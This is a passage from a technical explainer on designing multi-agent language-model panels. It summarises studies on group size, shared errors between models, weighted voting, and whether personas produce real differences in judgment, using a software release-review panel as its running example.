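If all the answers point the same way, one share is 1, the rest are 0, and K* is 1. If all $n$ answers are at right angles to each other, the shares are equal and K* is $n$. If five agents give answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, one share is 0.92, the other four are 0.02 each, and K* is about 1.5.

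On ARC, a set of school science questions, agents that voted had a K* of about 1.20 when they were identical and 1.52 when they were fully diverse, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But K* also rises when agents differ only in how they write. Personas alone raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while different models raised K* by only 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Across all experiments, the correlation between K* and accuracy was about 0.4, but it was 0.23 when K* was computed with another embedding model.

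Yang and colleagues therefore calculated K* separately for the agents that answered correctly and those that answered wrongly. The number of agents and the type of group together explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the overall K* raised this to 21%, and using the variety among correct answers instead raised it to 39%. Also including the variety among wrong answers barely increased it further. They conclude that only variety among correct answers reliably helps.

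Part of this result may be built into the measure. K* can't exceed the number of answers it covers, so a group with nine correct agents can have more variety among its correct answers than a group with two. High accuracy can therefore cause a high value as well as result from one. This version of K* also needs an answer key, so a designer can use it on test questions but not on new decisions. The overall K* is best used as a warning. If it hardly changes when the panel grows from five agents to nine, the four new agents are probably repeating the others.

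### When more agents make a discussion worse

Adding an agent to a discussion, unlike adding one to a vote, gives the other agents more to read and more mistakes to copy. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight agents that ran on the same model but had different personalities, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the agent that spoke first wrote the final answer. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding agents only lowered accuracy. With models of about 70 billion parameters, the researchers report that accuracy rose and then fell. On college physics, the best group size was two agents for Qwen and four for Llama.

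This pattern is claimed only for systems in which at least two group sizes do as well as a single agent, so the rise is partly a matter of definition. In several subjects, the larger Llama model was most accurate as a single agent. Its accuracy on formal logic fell from 58.8% with one agent to 25.5% with eight. On philosophy, it fell from 94.1% with one agent to 60.8% with four, then rose to 74.5% with eight.

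In one of the transcripts, three agents had to find all the roots of a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 5, where only the numbers 0 to 4 need checking. They correctly found that 0 is a root and 1 is not. One agent then tested 2 in the wrong polynomial, and none of them noticed. The group never tested 3 or 4 and answered that 0 was the only root, although 4 is also a root.

Longer transcripts might explain the decline, since models can lose track of a long text. To test this, Li, Gu and colleagues added neutral filler so that all group sizes had inputs of the same length. Qwen's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. But they used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is only four answers out of 51. In a second kind of discussion, built with the software AutoGen,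 Llama scored 75% on algebra with five agents and 50% with six. It seems unlikely that adding one agent lowered accuracy that much. Llama's large losses on formal logic suggest that a discussion can be too big. The peaks are weaker evidence for any particular best size.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a larger comparison over a narrower range, found that group size had hardly any effect. It tested groups of three and five agents on Wason tasks, logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Groups of three had a final score of 0.789 out of 1 and groups of five 0.798, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger groups, agents corrected wrong initial answers more often, but they also seemed to switch away from right answers more often.

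A more widely publicised figure, 16 agents, comes from NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), which announces joint work with Harvard University and describes an optimal range of group sizes. In the underlying study, *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent saw a different small piece of a hidden flag, and the agents exchanged guesses in pairs about which country it belonged to. In groups running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and declined in larger groups of up to 128.

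This happens because larger groups are more likely to hold both decisive and misleading evidence. Suppose 30% of the pieces of the flag identify the true country and 5% point clearly to a wrong one. In 24% of groups of four, no agent has a piece that identifies the true country, while groups of 16 almost always have one. But 56% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64 also have at least one agent with a misleading piece. Agents with clear evidence mostly keep their view and the others copy what they hear, so large groups tend to split into two camps. They agree on a wrong country less often than small groups do, but they also fail more often to agree on the right one. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, more evidence alone doesn't produce the peak. Undecided agents must also lean towards one answer.

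The number 16 therefore doesn't apply to the software panel, whose agents all read the same material. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's own account of the experiment, Shaw also calls the number specific to the task, the model and the way the agents communicate.

### Long tasks with tools

Agents that search the web or edit software over many steps must also divide the work and the available computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations on six benchmarks of such tasks, with the same tools and matched computation. Groups scored as much as 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, and as much as 70.0% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can do side by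 side. In the planning game, each agent had less computation and had to pass on the state of the plan in short messages.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45% on a task. Designers have reason not to treat this as a fixed limit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that the tasks with high and low single-agent scores come from different benchmarks, so the kind of task, rather than the agent's skill, could be the cause. The same improvement in the odds of success also adds fewer percentage points when the score is already high. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 93.1%. The limit doesn't hold for simple votes, since voting greatly improved the arithmetic answers in the experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li, where a single agent already got 81% right.

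### A stopping rule for the panel

The software company can find a good size for its voting panel from a single batch of answers. It collects, say, 300 past changes for which it now knows the right decision and has the model judge each one 15 times, separately and with the panel's prompt. A program then draws random sets of 1, 3, 5 and more of these answers and calculates how often the majority is right at each size. Odd numbers avoid ties. Starting from one agent, the company adds two more as long as

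$$\text{gain in accuracy} \times \text{cost of a wrong decision} > \text{cost of the extra calls}$$

Suppose a wrong decision costs $50 on average and a call costs 25 cents. Two more calls cost 50 cents, so they have to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point to cover their cost. For the blind-spot panel, going from one agent to three adds 3.6 points, which is worth it. Going from three to five adds 0.97 points, worth about 49 cents, so the panel should stop at three. If the agents' errors were independent, the same rule would justify fifteen agents. If accuracy falls as the number of agents grows, as in the weak-area panel, the company should use one agent and improve that agent's prompt or evidence.

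In a test of 300 changes, one percentage point is only three changes. If a gain could be luck, the company should keep the smaller panel or test more changes. It should also check its final choice on changes it didn't use to choose the panel. The calculation applies only to votes. If the agents discuss, their answers depend on who else is in the group, so the company has to run the discussion again at each size.

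The company can lower the cost by making the calls one at a time and stopping when the remaining votes can't change the result, though decisions then take longer. With this method, a vote of three in the blind-spot panel takes 2.2 calls on average and a vote of five takes 3.3. Going from three agents to five then costs about 28 cents for a gain worth 49 cents. Going from five to seven would cost another 28 cents for a gain worth about 15 cents.

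## Choosing which models to combine

Adding a different model may correct errors that copies of one model share, but a weaker model may also cause the group to get questions wrong that the first model answered correctly. A designer can estimate both effects before building a group by testing each model on questions with known answers.

### Counting shared errors

Suppose models A and B each judge 100 past software changes and each gets 80 right. If their errors were independent, B would be wrong on a fifth of the 20 changes that A gets wrong, so they would share 4 errors. Suppose they actually share 12:

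| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The error correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. B is right on 8 changes that A gets wrong and wrong on 8 that A gets right, so adding B to a group that runs on A creates 8 chances to correct a wrong decision and 8 chances to make a right one wrong. If the errors were independent, there would be 16 of each.

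Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, calls these chances rescue and damage. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the better model, $q$ that of the weaker one, $r$ the share of items that only the weaker model gets right, and $d$ the share that only the better one gets right. Then

$$d = r + (p - q)$$

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any two models. If the second model is 15 points less accurate than the first, it can spoil 15 more items out of 100 than it can repair, however different its errors are. Model C in the next table is an example, with 65 changes right and 14 errors shared with A.

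| Partner for A | Accuracy | Shared errors | Rescue | Damage | Correlation | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 65% | 14 | 6 | 21 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

C has the lower correlation with A, so it looks like the better complement, yet it offers fewer repairs and far more damage. The correlation is low partly because C makes 35 errors and A only 20. At least 15 of C's errors can't be shared, so the correlation between these two models could never exceed 0.68. Ali corrects for this by dividing the correlation by its highest possible value, which gives

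$$\rho_{\text{adj}} = 1 - \frac{r}{q(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the rescue share that independent errors would produce. For C, it is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the adjusted correlation is 1 − 0.06/0.13 = 0.54. The adjusted correlation is 1 if the weaker model is never right where the better one is wrong, and 0 if it is right as often there as anywhere else.

### How many chances a vote converts

The group benefits from B's 8 rescues only if it prefers B's answer on those changes. In Ali's experiments, each model answered every question 24 times, and a program added up the answers, usually counting each of the weaker model's answers as two thirds of a vote. Suppose the right decision is "hold", and A gives it 10 times out of 24 while B gives it 20 times. "Hold" then gets 10 + 13.3 = 23.3 votes and "approve" gets 14 + 2.7 = 16.7, so B corrects A's error. If A had answered "approve" all 24 times,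 even 24 correct answers from B would have added up to only 16 votes. This kind of vote therefore mostly changes decisions on which the better model gives mixed answers.

If the vote converts a share α of the rescue chances into repairs and a share γ of the damage chances into new errors, the gain over the better model alone is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx \alpha r - \gamma d$$

The exact formula has two more terms, one for questions that both models get wrong but the vote gets right, and one for the reverse. In Ali's data, each term changed accuracy by less than 0.12 points on average, so pooling two models' answers almost never helps on questions they both get wrong.

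On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165, probably because models waver more when they are wrong. At these rates, B would raise A's accuracy by 1.4 points (0.338 × 8 − 0.165 × 8 = 1.4), while C would lower it by 1.4 points (0.338 × 6 − 0.165 × 21 = −1.4). A second model therefore helps if it brings fewer than about two chances of damage for each chance of rescue.

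Ali tested this on all 45 pairs of ten models that anyone can download, each with 20 to 31 billion parameters. The models answered 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 98 digital forensics questions that required them to examine disk images and network recordings with software tools. He estimated α and γ on SuperGPQA and used the same values to predict the gains on the other two tests. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the predicted order of the 45 pairs matches the actual order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

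| Test | Pairs more accurate than their better model | Rank correlation of predicted and actual gains |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 20 of 45 | 0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 of 45 | 0.51 |
| Digital forensics | 7 of 45 | 0.84 |

Most pairs did worse than their better member. The largest gain on SuperGPQA was 2.7 points, and the average pair lost 3.5 points on the forensic questions. The ordinary error correlation was little help in picking out the good pairs, since it explained at most 9% of the variation in gains on any test.

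The formula, which Ali calls a law, is useful in practice for ranking candidates. On GPQA Diamond, its predictions were typically off by 1.9 points, while predicting no change would have been off by 1.7. If each model has answered every test question at least twice, a designer can test the vote on the recorded answers instead of using the formula. With two answers per model, this ranked the SuperGPQA pairs much better than the formula did (0.90 against 0.73). The formula is most helpful when only one answer per model is available, as in ordinary benchmark results.

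The weight of the second model's votes also matters. At equal weights, the average SuperGPQA pair lost 0.8 points on questions that Ali had set aside for testing. When he used the other questions to choose a weight for each pair, the average pair gained 0.5 points on the test questions. On the forensic questions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 31.1% and Gemma-4-31B scored 22.4%. Counting each of Gemma's answers as two thirds of a vote lowered the pair's accuracy by 0.5 points, but counting each as a sixth of a vote or less raised it by 1.5 points, because Gemma's answers could then do little more than break ties. That gain comes from only two questions.

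### Mixed groups against single-model groups

The largest reported gains from mixing recent models come from *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compared debates among three copies of one model with debates among three different models. The mixed group of small models combined Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, and was compared with three copies of Qwen3-8B. The mixed group of large models combined DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was compared with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the agents in these comparisons had a persona.

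| Test | Models | Single-model debate (%) | Mixed-model debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | small | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with large numbers) | small | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| ARC-C (school science) | small | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | small | 40.0 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | large | 53.3 | 86.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad maths) | large | 21.0 | 37.0 |
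| MedXpertQA (clinical medicine) | large | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | large | 74.0 | 82.0 |

The mixed group won all eight comparisons, and won all eight again when Wu and colleagues added a trained controller that decides whose answers each agent reads. But they give no separate scores for GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. If either model solves most of the AIME problems by itself, the jump from 53.3% to 86.7% (ten more problems out of 30) could come from adding a model that is better at math.

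The small group's jump on GPQA Diamond is harder to explain by a stronger member. Qwen3-8B alone scored 36.7% there. In tests for M3MAD-Bench, Li and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 30.6% on GPQA, the larger set that contains the Diamond questions. Unless GLM-4-9B is far better than both, the three models together reached a higher accuracy than any of them reaches alone. A single result on 150 questions can't establish that mixing itself can help, but it is the best sign of this in these data.

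Li and colleagues used a harder baseline. They built groups of three agents from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared each mixed group with the worst and best single-model groups in three kinds of debate. The scores are averages over three text benchmarks and three image benchmarks.

| Questions | Kind of debate | Worst single model (%) | Mixed (%) | Best single model (%) |
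|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ordinary | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text | one agent must oppose another | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text | each agent reasons by a different method | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images | ordinary | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images | one agent must oppose another | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images | each agent reasons by a different method | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Four of the six mixed groups scored between the two single-model groups, one tied with the best, and one beat it. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the benchmark's main results give slightly different averages for some of the single-model groups. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing models rarely improves performance. Still, every mixed group scored far above the worst single-model group and usually close to the best. A designer who can't tell in advance which model suits the task can therefore use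 a mixed group to avoid the worst model's low score.

Li and colleagues also read through 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. Adding a model can prevent this kind of failure only if the new model doesn't share the mistaken assumption. In another 17, the right answer had come up in the discussion, but the aggregator missed it in the final step. Adding a model that knows the answer doesn't prevent these failures unless the aggregator improves as well.

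### What the strength of the members explains

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, varied the strength of the team members. They sorted 19 small open models into strong, middling and weak ones by how well each answers alone, and built 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds. For comparison, each model in the team also answered three times independently, and a program took the majority of the nine answers. The debate also produces nine answers but uses more tokens. The table shows average accuracy on 100 questions each in arithmetic, school maths, academic knowledge and common sense.

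| Team | Debate (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| One of each | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Over all 80 teams, the debate scored 1.0 point lower than the vote, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.6 points. A second set of questions gave nearly the same result. Teams of three strong models were the only composition for which debate had a clear lead, of 0.4 points. (Ferreira and colleagues write of 230 mixed teams, but their results list 150, including teams of two and four models.)

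Replacing one of three weak models with a strong one raised the vote's accuracy by 12.6 points, while replacing one of three strong models with a weak one lowered it by only 1.0. One likely reason is that weak models scatter their wrong answers over several options, so a strong model that gives the same right answer three times can win with little support. A strong model loses this advantage on a panel that can only answer "approve" or "hold", because all the wrong votes go to the same option.

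Ferreira and colleagues conclude from these results that a team's accuracy depends on how capable its members are rather than on how much they differ. The table alone can't show this, since every team in it combines three different models, but their scores for single models allow a rough comparison. A vote among nine answers from Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the 19 models in such votes, averaged 93.5% on the same questions. The mixed votes among three strong models averaged 93.2%, so using only the best model would have lost no accuracy.

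Ferreira and colleagues also recommend pooling votes from several small models because, they say, this substantially beats the best single model. They found 19 cases where a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points, and voting did even better in those cases. However, the best member had answered only once, and sampling one model repeatedly can produce gains of that size. A vote among nine of its own answers raised Ministral-3-8B from 61% to 76% on the common-sense questions and Granite-4.1-8B from 67% to 82% on the academic ones.

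Using different models does seem to make discussion more productive in one respect. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical agents overturned 42.9%. A designer who has already decided to use a debate therefore has some reason to mix models.

### Why the studies disagree

A large gap in ability can cancel the benefit of diversity, even when the models make independent errors. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time votes with two partners on whether to approve or hold, and all three make independent errors. If the partners are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 86% of the time. If they are each right only 65% of the time, the majority is right 78.7% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. In this example, each partner has to be right more than two thirds of the time for the group to beat the best model. If the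 models share errors, the partners usually have to be better still.

Whether the group with the 65% partners succeeds depends on the baseline. It scores almost nine points above its members' average of 70%, but slightly below its best member. Yang and colleagues, in their study of group size, used the average of the three single-model groups as the baseline, Wu and colleagues used one member model, and Li and colleagues used the best one. This difference alone would make Li and colleagues' results look the least favourable to mixing. For a designer who can test the candidates, the relevant baseline is the best model given the group's whole budget.

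Giving a weaker model's votes less weight can prevent the loss without excluding the model. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted votes by each model's accuracy, the vote gained about 0.3 points in teams of three models and 1.2 in teams of two. For independent voters with two options, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The model at 80% gets a weight of 1.39 and each partner at 65% gets 0.62, so the partners together can't outvote the better model. The group is then right 80% of the time, the same as the better model alone.

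With more than two options, the weight of a model's vote has to be $\log(p(K-1)/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $K$ is the number of options. Ferreira and colleagues first tried the two-option formula on all their questions and lost 1.7 points. A model that is right 40% of the time on five-option questions does twice as well as guessing, but the two-option formula gives it a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose.

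Whether two models combine well also depends on the task. In Ali's experiments, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B scored 69.0% and 67.9% on SuperGPQA, and combining them with equal weights raised accuracy to 70.8%. On GPQA Diamond, adding Qwen's votes lowered Gemma's accuracy at every weight he tried. On the forensic questions, Qwen scored almost nine points higher than Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 69.4% on GPQA Diamond, got none of the forensic questions right in a vote among its own 24 answers to each question. Public leaderboard scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing models on the company's own software changes.

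### Shared errors across developers

Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors only slightly. Ali reports the adjusted correlation for all 45 pairs of models on SuperGPQA. Averaging his figures gives 0.70 for the seven pairs from the same developer and 0.63 for the other 38. On average, a model from another developer offered only about 37% of the rescues that independent errors would have. Two of Google's Gemma models had the highest overlap, at 0.78, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash reached 0.76.

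Some of this overlap probably comes from similar training data, and some from questions too hard for any model of this size. The figures don't separate the two causes, but both make voting less accurate. The figures also don't show how often two models that fail on the same question give the same wrong answer.

Low overlap in errors isn't enough either. Of the ten models, Mistral's Magistral-Small had the errors that overlapped least with the others', with adjusted correlations between 0.48 and 0.59. But its accuracy on SuperGPQA was only 47.4%, almost 22 points below Gemma-4-31B. Ali's formula predicts that adding it to Gemma would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. Qwen3.6-27B's errors overlap more with Gemma's, at 0.66, but it is nearly as accurate as Gemma. The formula predicts a gain of 1.1 points for that pair, and the actual gain at the same weights was 1.5.

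On matters of judgment, the developer may make more difference. Ferreira and colleagues had language models decide whether a reference article supports, contradicts or leaves open each claim in a generated biography. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with each other at 0.76, although one is six times the size of the other. Google's Gemma-3-27B agreed with each of them at only about 0.57. When the models instead checked facts from the article against the biography, the OpenAI models again agreed at 0.76, but their agreement with Gemma was below 0.4. Gemma was also consistently more lenient.

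These figures measure agreement between the judges, not shared errors, because there are no human ratings of the same claims to show which judge was right. They suggest that judges from one company may agree because they apply the same standard. Where a release decision concerns acceptable risk, a model from a second developer can at least show that the standard is open to dispute.

### Selecting models for the panel

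Suppose the software company has four candidate models for its five-agent panel. It can use its 300 past changes, for which the right decisions are known, to choose among them.

1. It checks that each candidate can do the job alone, which includes reading all the material and giving an answer the program can interpret. If the agents will debate, each model also needs room for the full discussion. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, transcripts outgrew the limits set for five models, which then returned empty answers that counted as wrong. This alone made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the difference almost vanished after they raised the limits.

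2. Each candidate judges every change five times, in the same way as for choosing the panel's size. That takes 6,000 calls, or $1,500 at 25 cents per call.

3. A program uses the recorded answers from half of the changes to calculate the accuracy of every possible panel. Four models can fill five seats in 56 ways, and four of these are single-model panels. None of this requires new calls.

4. The company takes the best mixed panel and the best single-model panel and compares them on the other 150 changes, because the best of 52 mixed panels will owe some of its score to luck.

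Only the changes on which the two panels disagree affect the final comparison. Suppose the mixed panel is right on 14 changes that the single-model panel gets wrong, and wrong on 6 that the single-model panel gets right. Its accuracy is then 5.3 percentage points higher. If the two panels were equally accurate, the mixed one would still do at least this well in about 6% of such tests. The company might accept that risk or test more changes first. If the numbers were 8 and 6, it should keep the single-model panel, which is easier to maintain.

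When copies of a model nearly always agree, a model with three of the five seats decides nearly everything, and the other two agents add cost but rarely change the result. If A and B have two seats each and another model, D, has the fifth, no model has a majority, and D decides whenever A and B disagree. In the table at the start of this section, A and B disagree on 16 changes. If D is right on 12 of those, the panel gets 72 + 12 = 84 changes right, compared with 80 for A or B alone. If D is right on only 6, the panel gets 78. The panel's score therefore depends on D's accuracy on the disputed changes, and a model with a mediocre overall score may be the best choice for the fifth seat.

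The company should also look at which errors the mixed panel repairs and which it introduces. Suppose the 14 repairs are all sound changes that the single-model panel would have held, and the 6 new errors are all faulty changes that the mixed panel lets through. If a needless delay costs $20 and a faulty release costs $500, the repairs save $280 but the new errors cost $3,000, so the mixed panel would be the worse one to deploy despite its higher accuracy.

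## Giving agents personas to obtain different views

Personas are the easiest way to make a group more varied, because the designer can keep the best model and write a different prompt for each agent. A few sentences of prompting could give the software panel a security engineer, a sceptic and a product manager. This is worth doing only if the agents then judge some changes differently, rather than giving the same verdicts in different styles.

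### Telling a different judgment from a different style

A designer can compare the agents in three respects:

- wording: whether a reader or a program can tell from a text which persona wrote it
- answers: how often agents with different personas give different answers
- errors: how often one persona is right on an item that another gets wrong

A vote depends only on the agents' answers and errors, and differences in both need to be compared with a baseline. Two runs of the same prompt already disagree on some items by chance, so personas have to produce more disagreement than that to show an effect.

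Few researchers make this comparison. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that designers usually assign roles by hand and rarely test persona diversity as a variable of its own. Ferreira and colleagues did test it, with 23 small models and 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. They fed each model a one-sentence description of every persona and took the list of numbers with which the model represents it internally. They then scored every possible trio by the determinant of its table of cosine similarities. If all three pairs have the same similarity $s$, the score is

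$$D = 1 - 3s^2 + 2s^3$$

This value is 1 for three unrelated personas, 0 for three identical ones, and only 0.03 at $s = 0.9$. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues picked eleven of the 19,600 possible trios, ranging from the most alike to the most different, and had each trio debate for three rounds.

Compared with a debate without personas, the most similar trios scored 4.3 points lower on school maths, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on common sense. More varied trios did about as well as the most similar ones or slightly better, with the clearest recovery on academic questions (2.9 points). Although the personas changed the prompts a great deal, they hardly changed the spread of answers. More varied trios didn't disagree more in the first round, and within a model, the rank correlation between a trio's variety and its disagreement averaged −0.01.

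These personas had nothing to do with the questions, and talking in koans may distract a small model from arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that eccentric personalities don't produce useful disagreement, but weaker evidence about personas that suit the task, such as a security engineer who reviews code.

### How much of the behaviour comes from the persona

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, compared the influence of the persona and the underlying model. They simulated a social network in which 20 to 40 agents posted and commented, using two to four models at a time. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each had a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models.

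The simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments. A simple classifier that used only patterns of words and letters identified which of five models had written a text 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It identified which of 43 personas the model had been given 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the personas clearly affected the writing. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because picking one of 43 is harder than picking one of five. But the classifier still identified the model 90% of the time when the test texts came from personas left out of its training data, so each model has a style that persists when its persona changes.

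A fairer comparison uses one outcome for both. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and how much of the variation the model and the persona each explain:

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

In tests on new data, the model's share stayed about the same, but with four models the persona's share fell below zero, meaning that predicting from the persona was worse than guessing the average. The same persona got 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b.

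The number of comments measures how attractive a post is to other agents, not how an agent judges a question, so the study can't settle whether personas change verdicts. It does show that a persona can be recognisable in the text and still have little influence on what happens. If the software company checks its panel by reading the reviews, it may assume that five agents who write differently also hold different opinions.

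### Personas that fail together

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on errors. Three agents with different personas, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and whether the evidence covered every part of the claim. All three read the same evidence and answered separately, then had one chance to revise their answers after reading each other's arguments.

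Ji measured the error correlation for each pair of personas on six benchmarks with 1,950 examples in total:

| Benchmark | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth (generated answers) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| VitaminC (small factual edits) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
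| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Composed (four claims at once) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All together | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The advocate and the expert behave almost identically, although their prompts describe different jobs. The sceptic differs from them on only some benchmarks. On the Composed set, all three agents rejected almost every claim and so made the same mistakes, and the panel recognised only 4% of the claims that the evidence supported. The overall average correlation between the agents is 0.67, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents under the formula for the effective number of agents.

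Ji doesn't report the correlation between two copies with the same prompt, so we can't tell how much the personas reduced the overlap. But all three agents had the same model and evidence, so the differences between the pairs suggest that the sceptic's prompt changed its judgments.

The voting rule could then cancel the sceptic's contribution. A program combined the three verdicts, checking first for a majority. The sceptic's veto applied only if no two agents agreed, which required at least one of them to abstain. So when the advocate and the expert both wrongly accepted a claim, they outvoted the sceptic two to one.

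Applying the veto first wouldn't have corrected many of the panel's other errors. Ji tried eight versions of the persona prompts on 120 further examples, and the panel got 49 of them wrong with every version. In 40 of those 49, the evidence supported the claim but the panel rejected it. A veto can only add rejections, so it couldn't have corrected any of those 40.

### Persona collapse

A company that simulates customers or survey respondents may use hundreds of detailed personas. However, agents with very different descriptions often give responses that cluster together, while real people's responses spread out. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

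Xiao and colleagues wrote 1,144 personas, fictional people with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, political views and hobbies. Each of eight models played every persona and answered 44 questions from a standard personality test on a scale from 1 to 5. One persona's answers form a point in a 44-dimensional space. The researchers used three measures to compare this cloud of points with the answers of 2,058 people in the United States.

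Coverage is the share of the human range that the simulated population reaches. Around each human point, a program draws a sphere that extends to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour, and then counts the spheres with at least one simulated persona inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{human spheres that contain a simulated persona}}{\text{all human spheres}}$$

Uniformity shows whether the personas spread out or sit in a few clumps. The program picks random locations in the region that the personas occupy and adds up the distances from each location to the nearest persona. Call this sum $U$. It also picks the same number of personas and adds up the distances from each to its nearest fellow persona, which gives $W$. Then

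$$H = \frac{U}{U + W}$$

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and $H$ is about 0.5. Clumped personas are close to each other and far from most random locations, which makes $H$ higher. For example, if those distances average 1 and 9, $H$ is 0.9.

Complexity is the number of independent ways in which similar personas still differ. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. Xiao and colleagues estimate $d$ at each point from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

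$$\hat{d} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The table shows the human values and four of the models.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity ($H$) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (trained for role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (trained for role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

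Qwen3-4B's personas cover most of the human range but vary in only half as many ways as people do. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 84% of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her scores very well on uniformity and complexity, but its personas hardly overlap with real people. Much of its variety is probably noise, because when it wrote three introductions for the same persona, they differed almost as much as introductions for different personas.

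Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 added little coverage or complexity. It also didn't help when a model followed its personas closely. Qwen3-32B reliably gave higher scores to personas that were supposed to be high in a trait, but its high and low groups differed by 13.7 standard deviations. In research on people, a difference of two standard deviations is considered huge.

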